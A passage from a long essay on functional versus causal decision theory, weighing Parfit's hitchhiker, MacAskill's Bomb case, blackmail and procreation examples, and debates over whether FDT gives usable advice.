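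A second simulation used the prisoner's dilemma, where followers of FDT can gain by recognising and cooperating with each other. Each player saw a signal of the other's type. When the signal was about 65% accurate, FDT eventually dominated, but at 60% or below its followers always cheated and did no better than followers of CDT. The share of FDT followers in the population also mattered, as the share of constrained maximisers did for Gauthier. When CDT began with a large majority, FDT took over only because random mutations kept adding FDT followers until the two groups were about equal. Without mutation, CDT followers continued to outnumber FDT followers by about nine to one.

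The hitchhiker result also depends on the predictor always acting on her predictions and losing nothing by doing so. Real drivers might stop checking once most travellers were payers. Refusers would then do better and spread, until drivers had a reason to start checking again. The simulation doesn't include this cycle, or refusers who get better at looking like payers.

The simulation also doesn't include anyone who pays for a reason other than FDT. An agent who left the smaller prize behind out of habit would also average 9,910 a round. The simulation shows that a disposition to pay can spread under these conditions, but not that FDT is the best way to have one.

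### Caring about the driver

Schwarz asks whether evolution should have favoured the choices that FDT recommends, and answers that we can get many of the same benefits by changing what agents care about rather than how they decide. For example, if the man whom nobody dares to blackmail is too proud to pay, CDT also recommends that he expose a blackmailer.

The same works for the traveller. Suppose he would feel so guilty about cheating the driver that it would be as bad for him as losing $1,500. Once he is in town, paying the $1,000 is better for him than refusing, so he will pay if he follows CDT. If the driver can predict this with 99% accuracy, the traveller's expected loss is $10,990, the same as for a follower of FDT.

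Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about other people. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this would hardly matter because such situations almost never arise.

Frank had already given a similar explanation of human emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argues that consciously pursuing your own interests is often incompatible with achieving them, just as you can't be deliberately spontaneous. As Manson and colleagues describe the theory, which they also credit to Hirshleifer, feelings such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when it is to their disadvantage, and also produce expressions that are hard to fake, which lets cooperative people find each other. In the desert, the traveller's capacity for guilt takes the place of a contract if the driver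 can see that he has it.

A person would do even better by looking prone to guilt and keeping the money. Manson and colleagues point out that if a mutation let cheats produce the right expressions as easily as honest people do, it would spread. The result might be an arms race between deceivers and sceptics, with frequent cooperation and occasional cheating. Frank argued that people will evolve to scrutinise others more closely when meeting a cheat does them more harm. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* adds that, by the same reasoning, they should get better at deceiving when they gain more from cheating. Given the poor results for lie detection, the sceptics are probably not far ahead.

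Evolution can also favour something like paying without anyone having to read faces. Parents often make great sacrifices for their children, and families whose members didn't would have tended to die out. Natural selection can be compared to the driver, since we are here only because our ancestors were disposed to make these sacrifices, but a mother can't affect whether she was born by looking after her own children. Evolution may explain why she loves them, and because she does, looking after them is already rational according to CDT.

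### Different reasons for the same payment

A traveller might pay because he follows FDT or fears guilt, but he might also pay because he thinks it dishonourable to break a promise, because he pays his debts out of habit, or because he grew fond of the driver on the way into town. If the driver can predict each of these equally well, he is equally likely to survive whichever one would lead him to pay. So even if payers do much better in practice, their success doesn't show which procedure they used, or that it was rational.

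To compare the procedures, we need cases where they lead to different acts. If the driver takes everyone wearing a ring, a follower of FDT who knows this keeps the $1,000, while the honourable traveller pays because he promised. With transparent boxes, there is no promise to keep and nobody to cheat, so honour gives him no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. FDT does better in both cases if its follower knows what the driver or the predictor is responding to. But a traveller who can't bear to cheat anyone doesn't need to know this, and he will get a lift from any driver who can see what he is like.

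## What if the winning policy requires a certain loss?

A follower of FDT who pays the driver loses $1,000 by following a policy that usually saves her life. But the same reasoning can require much larger sacrifices, even from someone who has gained nothing from the policy. Critics think these cases show that an act can belong to a successful policy without being rational.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill begins with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what situation you are in and how much utility each option would bring, you should take the option that brings the most. You don't need expected utility theory in this case because you have no uncertain outcomes to average. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and adds that we could state a similar one for people who are nearly certain.

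A traveller who cares only about money violates Guaranteed Payoffs by paying, because he knows that paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. The researcher Stuart Armstrong commented on MacAskill's essay that getting the hitchhiker case right requires violating the principle, so it can't be that sound. But MacAskill doesn't think paying is the right act, only that it may be right to be the sort of person who pays. To persuade people who disagree with him about the hitchhiker, he needs a case where violating the principle looks much worse.

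### Bomb

In MacAskill's case Bomb, you face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there otherwise. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, but you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

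CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking Left and burning. This is because if your decision procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100.

To compare the policies, suppose the predictor considers what you would do on seeing a bomb. Let e be her error rate, C the cost of taking Right and D the loss from burning to death. People who would take Right lose C almost every time. People who would take Left lose nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, and then they lose D. By the prior, taking Left is the better policy when

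eD < C.

With C = $100 and e = 10⁻²⁴, this holds unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. If we put the loss at $1 billion, a thousand times the usual figure for dying in the desert, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁵. But someone who can see the bomb knows that they will burn to death if they take Left and lose only $100 if they take Right.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

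Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar conclusion about blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it starts, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay once the program is running, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A blackmailer can therefore target them safely. Followers of FDT refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly leaves them alone.

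An imperfect predictor will sometimes blackmail a refuser by mistake. If she does so with probability e, refusers expect to lose $1,000,000 × e, while payers always get blackmailed and lose $1,000. Refusing is therefore the better policy as long as e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09% and refusers expect to lose $900. A follower of FDT who receives the letter still refuses, although she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. (They also say that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but this appears to be a slip, because refusing would then cost her only $110 on average.)

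Schwarz makes refusing look even stranger by reducing the demand to $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, you would be ruined if the information came out, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if people who refuse seldom get blackmailed.

In 2022, a commenter named James correctly objected that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough given the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million, and no real blackmailer is likely to be that accurate. Schwarz replied that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible, and that FDT would then recommend accepting ruin rather than paying a dollar. He also concedes that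 neither side can prove its judgement about such a case from neutral premises.

### How does anyone come to face the bomb?

Demski would judge the two policies by their results across the whole experiment. If we ran it on 10²⁴ people who would take Left, about one would face a bomb and burn to death. The others would find the Left box empty and save $100 each, for a total of about $10²⁶.

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the unlucky person to a gambler who accepted excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. He adds that taking Left is part of the best strategy for the game as a whole. Taking Right follows only if we also require each later choice to be best on its own. Another commenter, Vaniver, says that criticising FDT over Bomb is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

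These comparisons help show that being disposed to take Left is a good bet. But the gambler and the passengers have no further decision to make, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still take Right. Suppose an airline gives a $100 discount to passengers who it predicts would never use the parachute under their seat. If crashes are rare enough, it may be worth being that sort of passenger. But if the plane is falling, it is hard to believe that the passenger should leave the parachute where it is, even though she has benefited from the discount and the person facing the bomb never gets any such benefit.

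Vaniver also describes a bet in which the loser does have a choice. A good predictor offers you $2 if you call a fair coin correctly, and you owe $1 if you don't. You can back out after losing, but if you win, the predictor pays you only if it predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. If its predictions are nearly perfect, people who would pay gain 50 cents on average and people who would back out gain nothing. Guaranteed Payoffs tells you to back out if you lose, which Vaniver takes as a reason to reject the principle. Many people would probably agree that you should pay, but they may think so because you agreed to the bet.

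### Is the case impossible?

If the predictor were perfect, nobody who would take Left could see a bomb, and no refuser would be blackmailed. In a 2019 comment on Schwarz's post, a reader called artifax argued that this makes the situations where FDT does worse logically impossible, except those where someone punishes people for following FDT. Schwarz replied that he meant the predictors to be fallible. MacAskill's predictor can also make mistakes, although extremely rarely.

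The rarity of these mistakes matters when choosing a policy, because the calculation gives them very little weight, but it matters less once one has happened. Similarly, a homeowner may have good reason not to buy insurance because house fires are rare, but that rarity doesn't give them a reason to stay inside if their house is burning.

The LessWrong user dxu argued that someone who refuses to pay the blackmailer is very likely only a hypothetical version of themselves, in a situation that almost certainly never happens. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

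A commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that if you really saw the bomb, you would more likely have been misinformed about the predictor than have encountered her one in a trillion trillion mistake. Taking Right might then be correct under FDT. If burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion, taking Left is the better policy only if the chance that a person with that policy meets a bomb, for any reason, is below one in ten million. Hardly anyone could have that much confidence in a predictor. This may explain why taking Left seems so obviously wrong, but MacAskill stipulates that you do have this confidence.

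### What did the simulation see?

In another comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, points out that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated person saw a bomb. If they saw an empty Left box, they would have taken it, so the predictor should have left the real box empty too. If you see a bomb, she must have made a mistake, and you should take Right. UDT also recommends taking Right in this case, because the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. Someone with this policy never burns, and pays $100 only once in a trillion trillion cases.

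Now suppose the simulated person did see a bomb. When you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Armstrong argues that you should take Left because, given the story's probabilities, you are almost certainly the simulation.

Whether this is true depends on what you would do. If you would take Left, your simulation always sees a bomb, but the real you sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. So if you see a bomb, the odds that you are the simulation are 10²⁴ to one. If you care about what happens to the real person, taking Left is worth the tiny risk, provided that burning to death is no worse than losing about $10²⁶. This threshold is the same as before, but here even a causal decision theorist can accept the argument, as in Neal's simulated version of Newcomb's problem.

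But if you would take Right, the predictor puts a bomb in the real box, so you see one whether you are real or simulated. With one simulation, you have an even chance of being the real person, so taking Left means a 50% risk of burning to death for a 50% chance of saving the real person $100. So if you expect to take Right, the argument gives you no reason to change your mind.

The possibility of being simulated gives the traveller a good reason to pay the driver, whatever he expects to do, but it doesn't give most people a good reason to take the bomb. Suppose the driver simulates the traveller once, and each version of him cares about the real one. If he would pay, he has about an even chance of being the simulation when he sees the town. If he would refuse, he is almost certainly the simulation, since the driver usually leaves the real refuser in the desert. Both chances are far above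 the one in a thousand at which CDT starts to recommend paying.

Both arguments assume that a simulated person would care about the real one. Dai thinks many people are selfish in a way that rules this out. Such a person reasons that if they are the simulation, they will disappear whatever they choose, and if they are real, taking Left will kill them, so they should take Right. UDT can't represent these values, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai concludes that one version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT as a theory for human beings.

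Someone objected that, before opening their eyes, this selfish person would have wanted to bind themselves to taking Left. Dai answered that the person hadn't done so, and admitted to not knowing how to argue that they should still take Left, short of showing that such selfish values are somehow wrong. The same difficulty arises for Parfit's traveller, who cares only about how well his own life goes. If he is selfish in this way, he has no reason to pay to rescue someone he is merely simulating.

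In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), Schmied restates Bomb to avoid these complications. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor, who doesn't need to simulate you, considers what you would do in exactly this situation, with the bomb in view. Instead of paying $100, people who take Right set off a glitter bomb and spend hours cleaning their living room. FDT still recommends taking Left, and its defenders can no longer assume that you might be the simulation.

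A commenter on MacAskill's essay had defended the simulation argument by suggesting that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person might itself be conscious. This is somewhat plausible for a predictor who is almost never wrong. Armstrong accepts that if the predictor doesn't simulate you, and you know she predicted Right, you should take Right. He compares this to waking up in the middle of the hitchhiker case, after the driver has already decided to save you.

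### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case in which followers of FDT have worse lives even though no predictor makes a mistake. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father might well have done so, and the man would never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have children, despite the misery. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless, because his choice can't affect whether he was born, and has a much better life.

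Whether FDT recommends having children depends on the payoffs and probabilities. Suppose never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life with children 6 and a childless life 10. Let p be the probability that he would never have existed if FDT recommended staying childless. Staying childless then has an expected value of 10(1 − p), so FDT recommends having children only if p is above 40%.

James, the commenter who defended FDT on blackmail, called the situation impossible. He argued that the father's existence didn't depend on the choice in the same way, so FDT would have told the father to stay childless. Schwarz replied that he hadn't said the father faced the same choice, only that the son had reason to believe it. This avoids the contradiction, but if the belief is false, Yudkowsky and Soares can call the problem unfair, since they require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. The example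 works best if the son is accurately uncertain about how similar his father's choice was.

Heighn, a defender of FDT, calls the case unfair for a different reason, explained in a January 2022 comment on Schwarz's post. A follower of CDT who stays childless has a good life, but if FDT recommended staying childless, its follower wouldn't exist, so the two face different payoffs. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic answers that followers of FDT could do better by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn replies that following CDT wasn't one of the options, and the critic responds that people who take his advice are still better off than Heighn's miserable parents.

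We can make the comparison more even by supposing that everyone's father followed the same theory as they do. Most potential followers of CDT would then never be born, but the few who were born would have better lives than the followers of FDT. To say that FDT wins, we would have to count people who never exist. This is harder to justify than counting the travellers who died in the desert, since they were real people.

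Procreation also differs from the hitchhiker case because the father doesn't predict what his son will do. Their choices are connected only because both follow FDT. An updateless causal decision theorist would pay a driver who read his face but would stay childless, because nothing about him could have affected his father's choice. So someone can reject what FDT implies about having children and still think the traveller should pay.

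### Why pay the driver but refuse to burn?

Many people think the traveller should pay but that nobody should take the bomb. There are several differences between the cases that might explain this:

| Case | Cost of following the policy now | Has the agent already benefited from it? | Does the agent owe anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | Yes | Not obviously |
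| Vaniver's bet, after losing | $1 | No | Perhaps |
| Blackmail | $999,000 | No | No |
| Bomb | Your life, minus $100 | No | No |

Gratitude probably explains part of why people would pay the driver but refuse to take Left in Bomb, as it may explain why they pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Discussing Newcomb's problem, Schwarz notes that real people care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing, as well as money. Bomb leaves little room for such concerns because everyone else is dead. But gratitude can't explain all of the difference. Even if the predictor were alive and you had promised her you would take Left, most people would tell you to break the promise.

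A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that Bomb exploits a bias about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. Most people, he says, wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. Yet people accept much larger risks of death whenever they drive to a cheaper shop. However, the risk in Bomb is no longer tiny once you have seen the bomb.

The same commenter proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left is then the better policy whenever the predictor is wrong less than 10% of the time. If you see that the fine is there, taking Left costs you $900 more than taking Right, which is less than the traveller pays the driver. Anyone who would still take Right must have some reason besides the thought of burning to death. We can also make the hitchhiker case harsher by having the driver demand one of the traveller's hands instead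 of money. Being willing to give up the hand could still be the better policy, but many people would probably be less sure that he should go through with it in town.

The remaining difference is whether the policy has worked. Travellers have to pay only after their policy has saved them, whereas a person disposed to take Left has to burn only in the one case in a trillion trillion where their policy failed. Schmied similarly contrasts transparent boxes, where you are in a possible reality that you only need to make real by taking one box, with Bomb, where you are in an "impossible reality" that your choice was supposed to rule out. Gauthier's later test also separates the cases, because the traveller is better off than if he had never committed to paying, while the person who burns is worse off than if they had never committed to taking Left.

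This seems to fit most people's intuitions better than gratitude or stakes alone, but FDT can't use it. FDT compares policies by their expected utility, regardless of whether the sacrifice comes after the policy has succeeded or failed. A follower of FDT has to accept burning to death for the same reason she pays the driver. Someone who wants to accept only the payment could say that the traveller is paying for a benefit he has actually received, but this faces the earlier objection that a past benefit gives him no reason to pay now.

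## Is the theory a method, or does it only restate which policy would win?

The argument about Bomb assumes that FDT recommends taking Left. Some critics doubt that it recommends anything. They complain that FDT tells people to do whatever would turn out best if their decision procedure recommended it, but doesn't explain how to work out what would happen. If they are right, FDT gives the traveller no advice.

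A forum commenter said that "logical decision theory", the family that includes FDT and UDT, often seems more like a formal statement of the perfect policy than a method for finding it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note". The harshest critic, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), calls it a "collection of suggestions" that gives almost no judgement in almost any case, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

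A decision theory is a method only if people can use it to reach a verdict from information they have before they know which act wins. "Take the fastest route home" describes the best route but doesn't help anyone find it, whereas a map with travel times and a rule for adding them up does. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller may know the fee, how bad it would be to die, and something about how the driver judges people. He can't start from the premise that paying is the winning policy, because the method is supposed to work that out.

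FDT tells the hitchhiker to suppose that his procedure outputs "pay", then that it outputs "refuse", and to compare the results. Critics ask how he is supposed to work out those results.

### Supposing something impossible

If the traveller's procedure in fact outputs "pay", Yudkowsky and Soares need him to suppose something mathematically false in order to consider refusing.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, points out that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a larger prime. They accept whatever follows, even a contradiction. But anything follows from a contradiction, so this reasoning would let the traveller show both that the driver would leave him to die if he refused to pay and that she would drive him home and give him $1,000 if he refused.

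He therefore needs a way to accept the first consequence and block the second. Schwarz argues that this is hard with ordinary probabilities. While the traveller supposes that his procedure outputs "refuse", he presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that it outputs "pay". Under the usual rules, anything entailed by a certainty is also certain, so "pay" would have probability 1 on a supposition that rules it out. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can easily adapt a theorem by Joyce that derives CDT from more basic constraints on preference.

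Demski replies that a partial substitute for ordinary probability already exists, called logical induction, which doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi can think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay adds that people don't know what they will do while they are still deciding. The traveller can then suppose either output without contradicting anything he has worked out.

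This makes the supposition less mysterious, but he still needs to know what else to change. Schwarz asks whether we can suppose a different output for one problem while holding fixed the outputs for others. If supposing that the traveller pays the driver meant supposing that he also pays blackmailers, paying the driver would look worse, because he would then attract blackmail. Intuitively the two are separate, but FDT has no stated rule that separates them.

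Schwarz also wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The traveller could suppose that he is the kind of agent who pays in this situation, which is an ordinary possibility, since some people pay and others don't. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar repair, in which people ask how well they would expect to do if they learned what their procedure outputs. But this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. That theory tells people not to smoke when one gene causes both smoking and cancer, which is advice FDT was supposed to avoid.

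We could revise the theory to count only what the supposition reveals about other algorithms, which would exclude the gene because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog objects with a case in which an algorithm checks whether people have the gene and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The revised theory still implies that they shouldn't smoke, although smoking does them no harm.

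### Are two processes running the same algorithm?

The easiest case for working out what else would change if you decided differently should be one where someone else is running exactly your algorithm. But MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and none wherever ours does. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the calculator is working out the sum and then giving its negative. If it marks a positive number there, the calculator is running the same algorithm as ours. The physical process is the same in both cases, so whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the display.

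*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply from July 2026, says that this doesn't matter. We can convert one calculator's answers into the other's by adding or removing a minus sign, and that is all the sameness we need for making decisions. More generally, the reply treats two processes as equivalent if we can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other.

A reader of the June essay gives an example in which someone could prove the equivalence. Twin computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma. They are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what the program does. That twin can then work out that if its own procedure cooperates, the other's does too, without deciding what the letters really mean.

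Allowing translation could make too many processes count as the same decision procedure. MacAskill worries that some process in the US economy might match a person's decision procedure, so that supposing the person decided differently would mean supposing the economy was different too. *Pragmatic FDT* excludes any match that the agent can't exploit, and nobody has proposed an exploitable match between a brain and the economy. Another of the essay's readers recommends the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, which requires internal states to match as well as outputs. By that standard, the economy would have to contain something like a simulation of a whole brain.

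But a strict standard doesn't help in the hitchhiker case, because a driver who glances at the traveller's face isn't strictly running the traveller's algorithm. According to a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, FDT would still need an account of when algorithms are similar enough, even if someone solved the problem of impossible suppositions. Without that account, we would have only "Self-FDT", whose followers reliably cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

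### When does a correlation count as dependence?

Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the driver accurately represent the traveller's algorithm, so they need to distinguish a representation of it from a trait that merely correlates with paying.

MacAskill doubts that there is a sharp line between a prediction and a mere correlation. Suppose a gene makes people take one box in Newcomb's problem and also, by some physical process, causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone looks at the gene, works out that its owner will take one box, and puts the money in. A follower of FDT would presumably want to take one box, because someone is now making a prediction. We can imagine a long series of cases between these two, in which the person filling the box understands slightly more each time about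 what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change in understanding would have to reverse FDT's advice.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the advice changes along such a series, sometimes more than once, and offers a procedure instead of looking for a line. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. They then look for parts of the world that seem to perform the same computation as they do, using ordinary methods such as inspecting code, trying varied inputs, or running randomised trials on someone who claims to predict people. For each likely match, they find the policy that would do best if the match were real, allowing for the chance that it isn't. If that policy has a higher expected utility than CDT's choice, they follow it. Otherwise they follow CDT.

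This is much closer to a usable method, and it explains why FDT should ignore the gene. To count the gene as a match, we would need evidence that it would have been different if its owner had decided differently. But the author accepts that agents who differ in how well they find matches will get different advice about the same problem.

### Three drivers

Suppose the traveller might meet any of three drivers, each of whom predicts with 99% accuracy whether the people she meets will pay. One simulates his reasoning, one reads his face, and one asks only about his nationality. The third case borrows from MacAskill's suggestion that, in Newcomb's problem, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two. In this driver's experience, 99% of Scots pay and 99% of the English don't, so she takes every Scot and nobody from England. The traveller is Scottish and knows which driver he has met.

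With the usual fee of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000 from dying, his expected losses are:

| How the driver decides | If he would pay | If he would refuse | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| She simulates his reasoning | $10,990 | $990,000 | Pay |
| She reads his face, which shows what he would do | $10,990 | $990,000 | Pay |
| She reads his face, which shows only a fixed trait that he has | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
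| She asks his nationality | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |

FDT's advice about the simulating driver is clearest if the simulation is exact. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT gives no advice if it isn't, because nobody can say whether a similar but different algorithm would also have changed its output. This seems too strong, since the driver's simulation might leave out the traveller's taste in music but still go through every step of his reasoning about the payment. He would have good reason to expect its conclusion to match his own. If the simulation skipped the reasoning and guessed the conclusion from his age, the driver's case would, under FDT, be more like that of the driver who asks about nationality.

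That driver is easy too, because his being Scottish doesn't depend on how he decides. MacAskill complains that FDT ignores such predictors and so doesn't recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was a large part of its appeal. In the hitchhiker case this doesn't seem much of a loss, since hardly anyone would think that a Scot saves his life by paying a driver who looked only at his passport. But the driver's method works only if most Scots don't reason this way. If they all learned how she chose and followed FDT, none of them would pay, and with equal numbers of Scottish and English travellers she would be right only about half the time.

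The driver who reads faces is the hardest case and the closest to Parfit's. If the traveller blushes because he has worked out that he would keep the money, his face depends on his decision, and under FDT he should pay. But if the driver is responding to an open, friendly face, which payers tend to have and which he would still have if he had decided to cheat her, he should refuse. A real driver's impression probably depends on both, and FDT has no rule for separating them. Arbital's version avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the driver sees the traveller's knowledge of what he will do.

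*Pragmatic FDT* gives surprising advice about a predictor who is just a perceptive person. Usually, it says, the agent should take both boxes and expect to be predicted correctly. This is hard to reconcile with its own procedure, because the agent only needs a small chance of a real match to make one-boxing worthwhile. We can calculate how small for the traveller. Let w be the chance that his face shows what he would do, with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the driver will take him whatever he would do. Being a payer reduces his expected loss by $979,010 in the first case and costs him $1,000 in the second. So paying is the better policy if

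w × $979,010 > (1 − w) × $1,000,

which is true whenever w is above about 0.1%.

So he doesn't need to know exactly how the driver reads faces. Someone who denies that there are facts about dependence could object that w isn't the probability of anything. But in this case, whether becoming a refuser would have changed his face is an ordinary causal question. Researchers could teach some travellers to refuse and see whether drivers become less willing to take them. An updateless causal decision theorist would rely on the same evidence.

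Bentham's Bulldog also objects that FDT could treat two predictors differently even if their predictions always agreed. Suppose one driver simulates the hitchhiker, another asks about his nationality, and they always reach the same verdict. A reader who discussed a similar pair of predictors replied that FDT gives the same advice about both if the simulation's verdict depends only on the trait the other predictor checks, even when someone decides otherwise. If the two drivers merely happen to have agreed so far, they might disagree about the next Scot who would refuse to pay, which gives him a good reason to treat them differently.

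### UDT with a stated model

Demski says that FDT was vague partly by design, as a general name for a family of theories, and that UDT is a better test of whether the family has any content. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he says UDT makes perfect sense for "single-player extensive-form games". These are problems with one agent, where we are given what can happen at each stage, how likely it is, and what the agent knows at each choice.

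We can describe the hitchhiker case this way by treating the traveller's choice about paying as occurring twice, once in the driver's prediction and once in town. He has the same information each time, so any policy must prescribe the same choice both times. UDT then recommends paying, by the same calculation as before. The traveller is only comparing two policies on a list, so he doesn't have to imagine that a mathematical truth is false.

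If the driver decides by asking about nationality, the hitchhiker's choice occurs only once, in town. Whether he gets a lift depends on where he was born, so UDT recommends refusing to pay. In both cases the verdict follows from the description of the driver. But somebody first has to decide which description fits, and for the driver who reads faces, that is the question we started with.

Several defenders of FDT reply that causal theories have similar gaps. On David Lewis's account, you work out what would happen if you acted differently by considering the closest possible world in which you do, but it is unclear whether there is a fact about which world is closest. Pearl's method relies on the idea of an intervention, an idea one reader calls fairly circular. If CDT can be useful while philosophers still disagree about these problems, the lack of a complete account of dependence doesn't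 make FDT empty.

This is a fair reply to the claim that FDT has no content, but it doesn't show that the two theories are equally clear. Schwarz denies that CDT needs impossible suppositions. When we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we can imagine that their decision procedure selects that option. A causal decision theorist can also easily imagine the traveller, once in town, putting the $1,000 back in his pocket and walking away.

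Another reader asked whether anyone had seen a problem that FDT's defenders couldn't answer, while admitting that some answers require difficult estimates. For example, an FDT follower deciding whether to vote needs to know how closely other voters' decisions are linked to theirs. The reader suggested voting if this influence on similar voters is at least 0.02. This rule is definite, but FDT doesn't supply the estimate of influence needed to apply it.

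### A program that calculates the best policy

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that does this kind of calculation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to act when one can't assign a probability to every possibility. An agent following it judges each policy by the worst expected result among the hypotheses the agent considers possible.

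They tested the program on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A policy is a probability, p, of taking one box. The predictor reads the policy and, if its accuracy is α, predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The program calculates the expected reward of each policy on a list and chooses the policy with the highest. If p is the probability of one-boxing, the expected reward in dollars is ten times the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing, plus 1 − p for the dollar in the transparent box. Raising p from 0 to 1 gains 10(2α − 1) and loses 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently found the best policy, and it switched to two-boxing when the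 predictor was little better than chance.

So a program can derive a policy from a description of the problem without being told which policy wins. But the description Aryal and colleagues give it already includes all the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and the fact that the prediction depends on the policy. They say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Because the program knows exactly what situation it is in, it has no worst case to guard against, and its method reduces to ordinary expected utility. A causal decision theorist could run the same calculation to decide which disposition to have, and still take both boxes.

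The calculation can also give results that aren't obvious from the idea that payers win. Sjölander shows that if people can choose at random, the best policy in Newcomb's problem depends on how much the prediction changes with each small change in the probability of taking both boxes. Sometimes the best probability is between 0 and 1. The same can happen in the desert if the driver can see exactly how likely each traveller is to pay and takes everyone whose chance is at least 50%. The best policy is then to toss a coin in town and pay only on heads, because this secures the lift as surely as always paying does but loses $500 on average instead of $1,000.

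### What the traveller has to put in

The theory does more than restate which policy wins, because the traveller can use it without knowing how earlier travellers fared, and a different driver can reverse the answer. He needs to know the fee, how bad dying would be, and how much being a payer would improve his chances of a lift. From these, he can calculate whether paying is the better policy, how accurate the driver has to be, and whether he would do better to choose at random.

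But he can't get the driver's accuracy from the theory, and a general figure might not apply to him. Neal requires that in Newcomb's problem nothing people know about themselves should change how accurate they expect the predictor to be, given what they choose. A traveller who knows he is a professional poker player with an unreadable face can't assume that a driver who is right about 99% of people will be right about him. If his face would look equally honest whatever he was going to do, then by the same calculation he should refuse.

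The traveller doesn't need to be able to run FDT himself. According to the comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, someone who works out what a follower of FDT would do, and copies it, isn't really following FDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, a clever machine might defect because it predicts that this person will cooperate whatever it does. But the driver has to give the lift before she is paid, and her fee is fixed, so she can't exploit the traveller in this way. If he reliably follows the advice to pay, he is as likely to get a lift as someone who worked it out for himself.

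The missing theory of dependence therefore hardly affects the verdict in the usual story, because, by stipulation, the driver's decision tracks what the traveller would do. The traveller can derive from this that paying is the better policy. But FDT and UDT also rest on the assumption that he should still compare policies once he is in town, so the calculation can't show that he should.

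## Are the two sides answering different questions?

Perhaps the traveller's two calculations don't conflict, because they answer different questions. CDT could be right that keeping the $1,000 is the rational act in town, and FDT could be right about the best way of making decisions. People on both sides have proposed reconciling the two theories this way. The difference in questions would explain why the two sides can agree on all the arithmetic and still fail to persuade each other.

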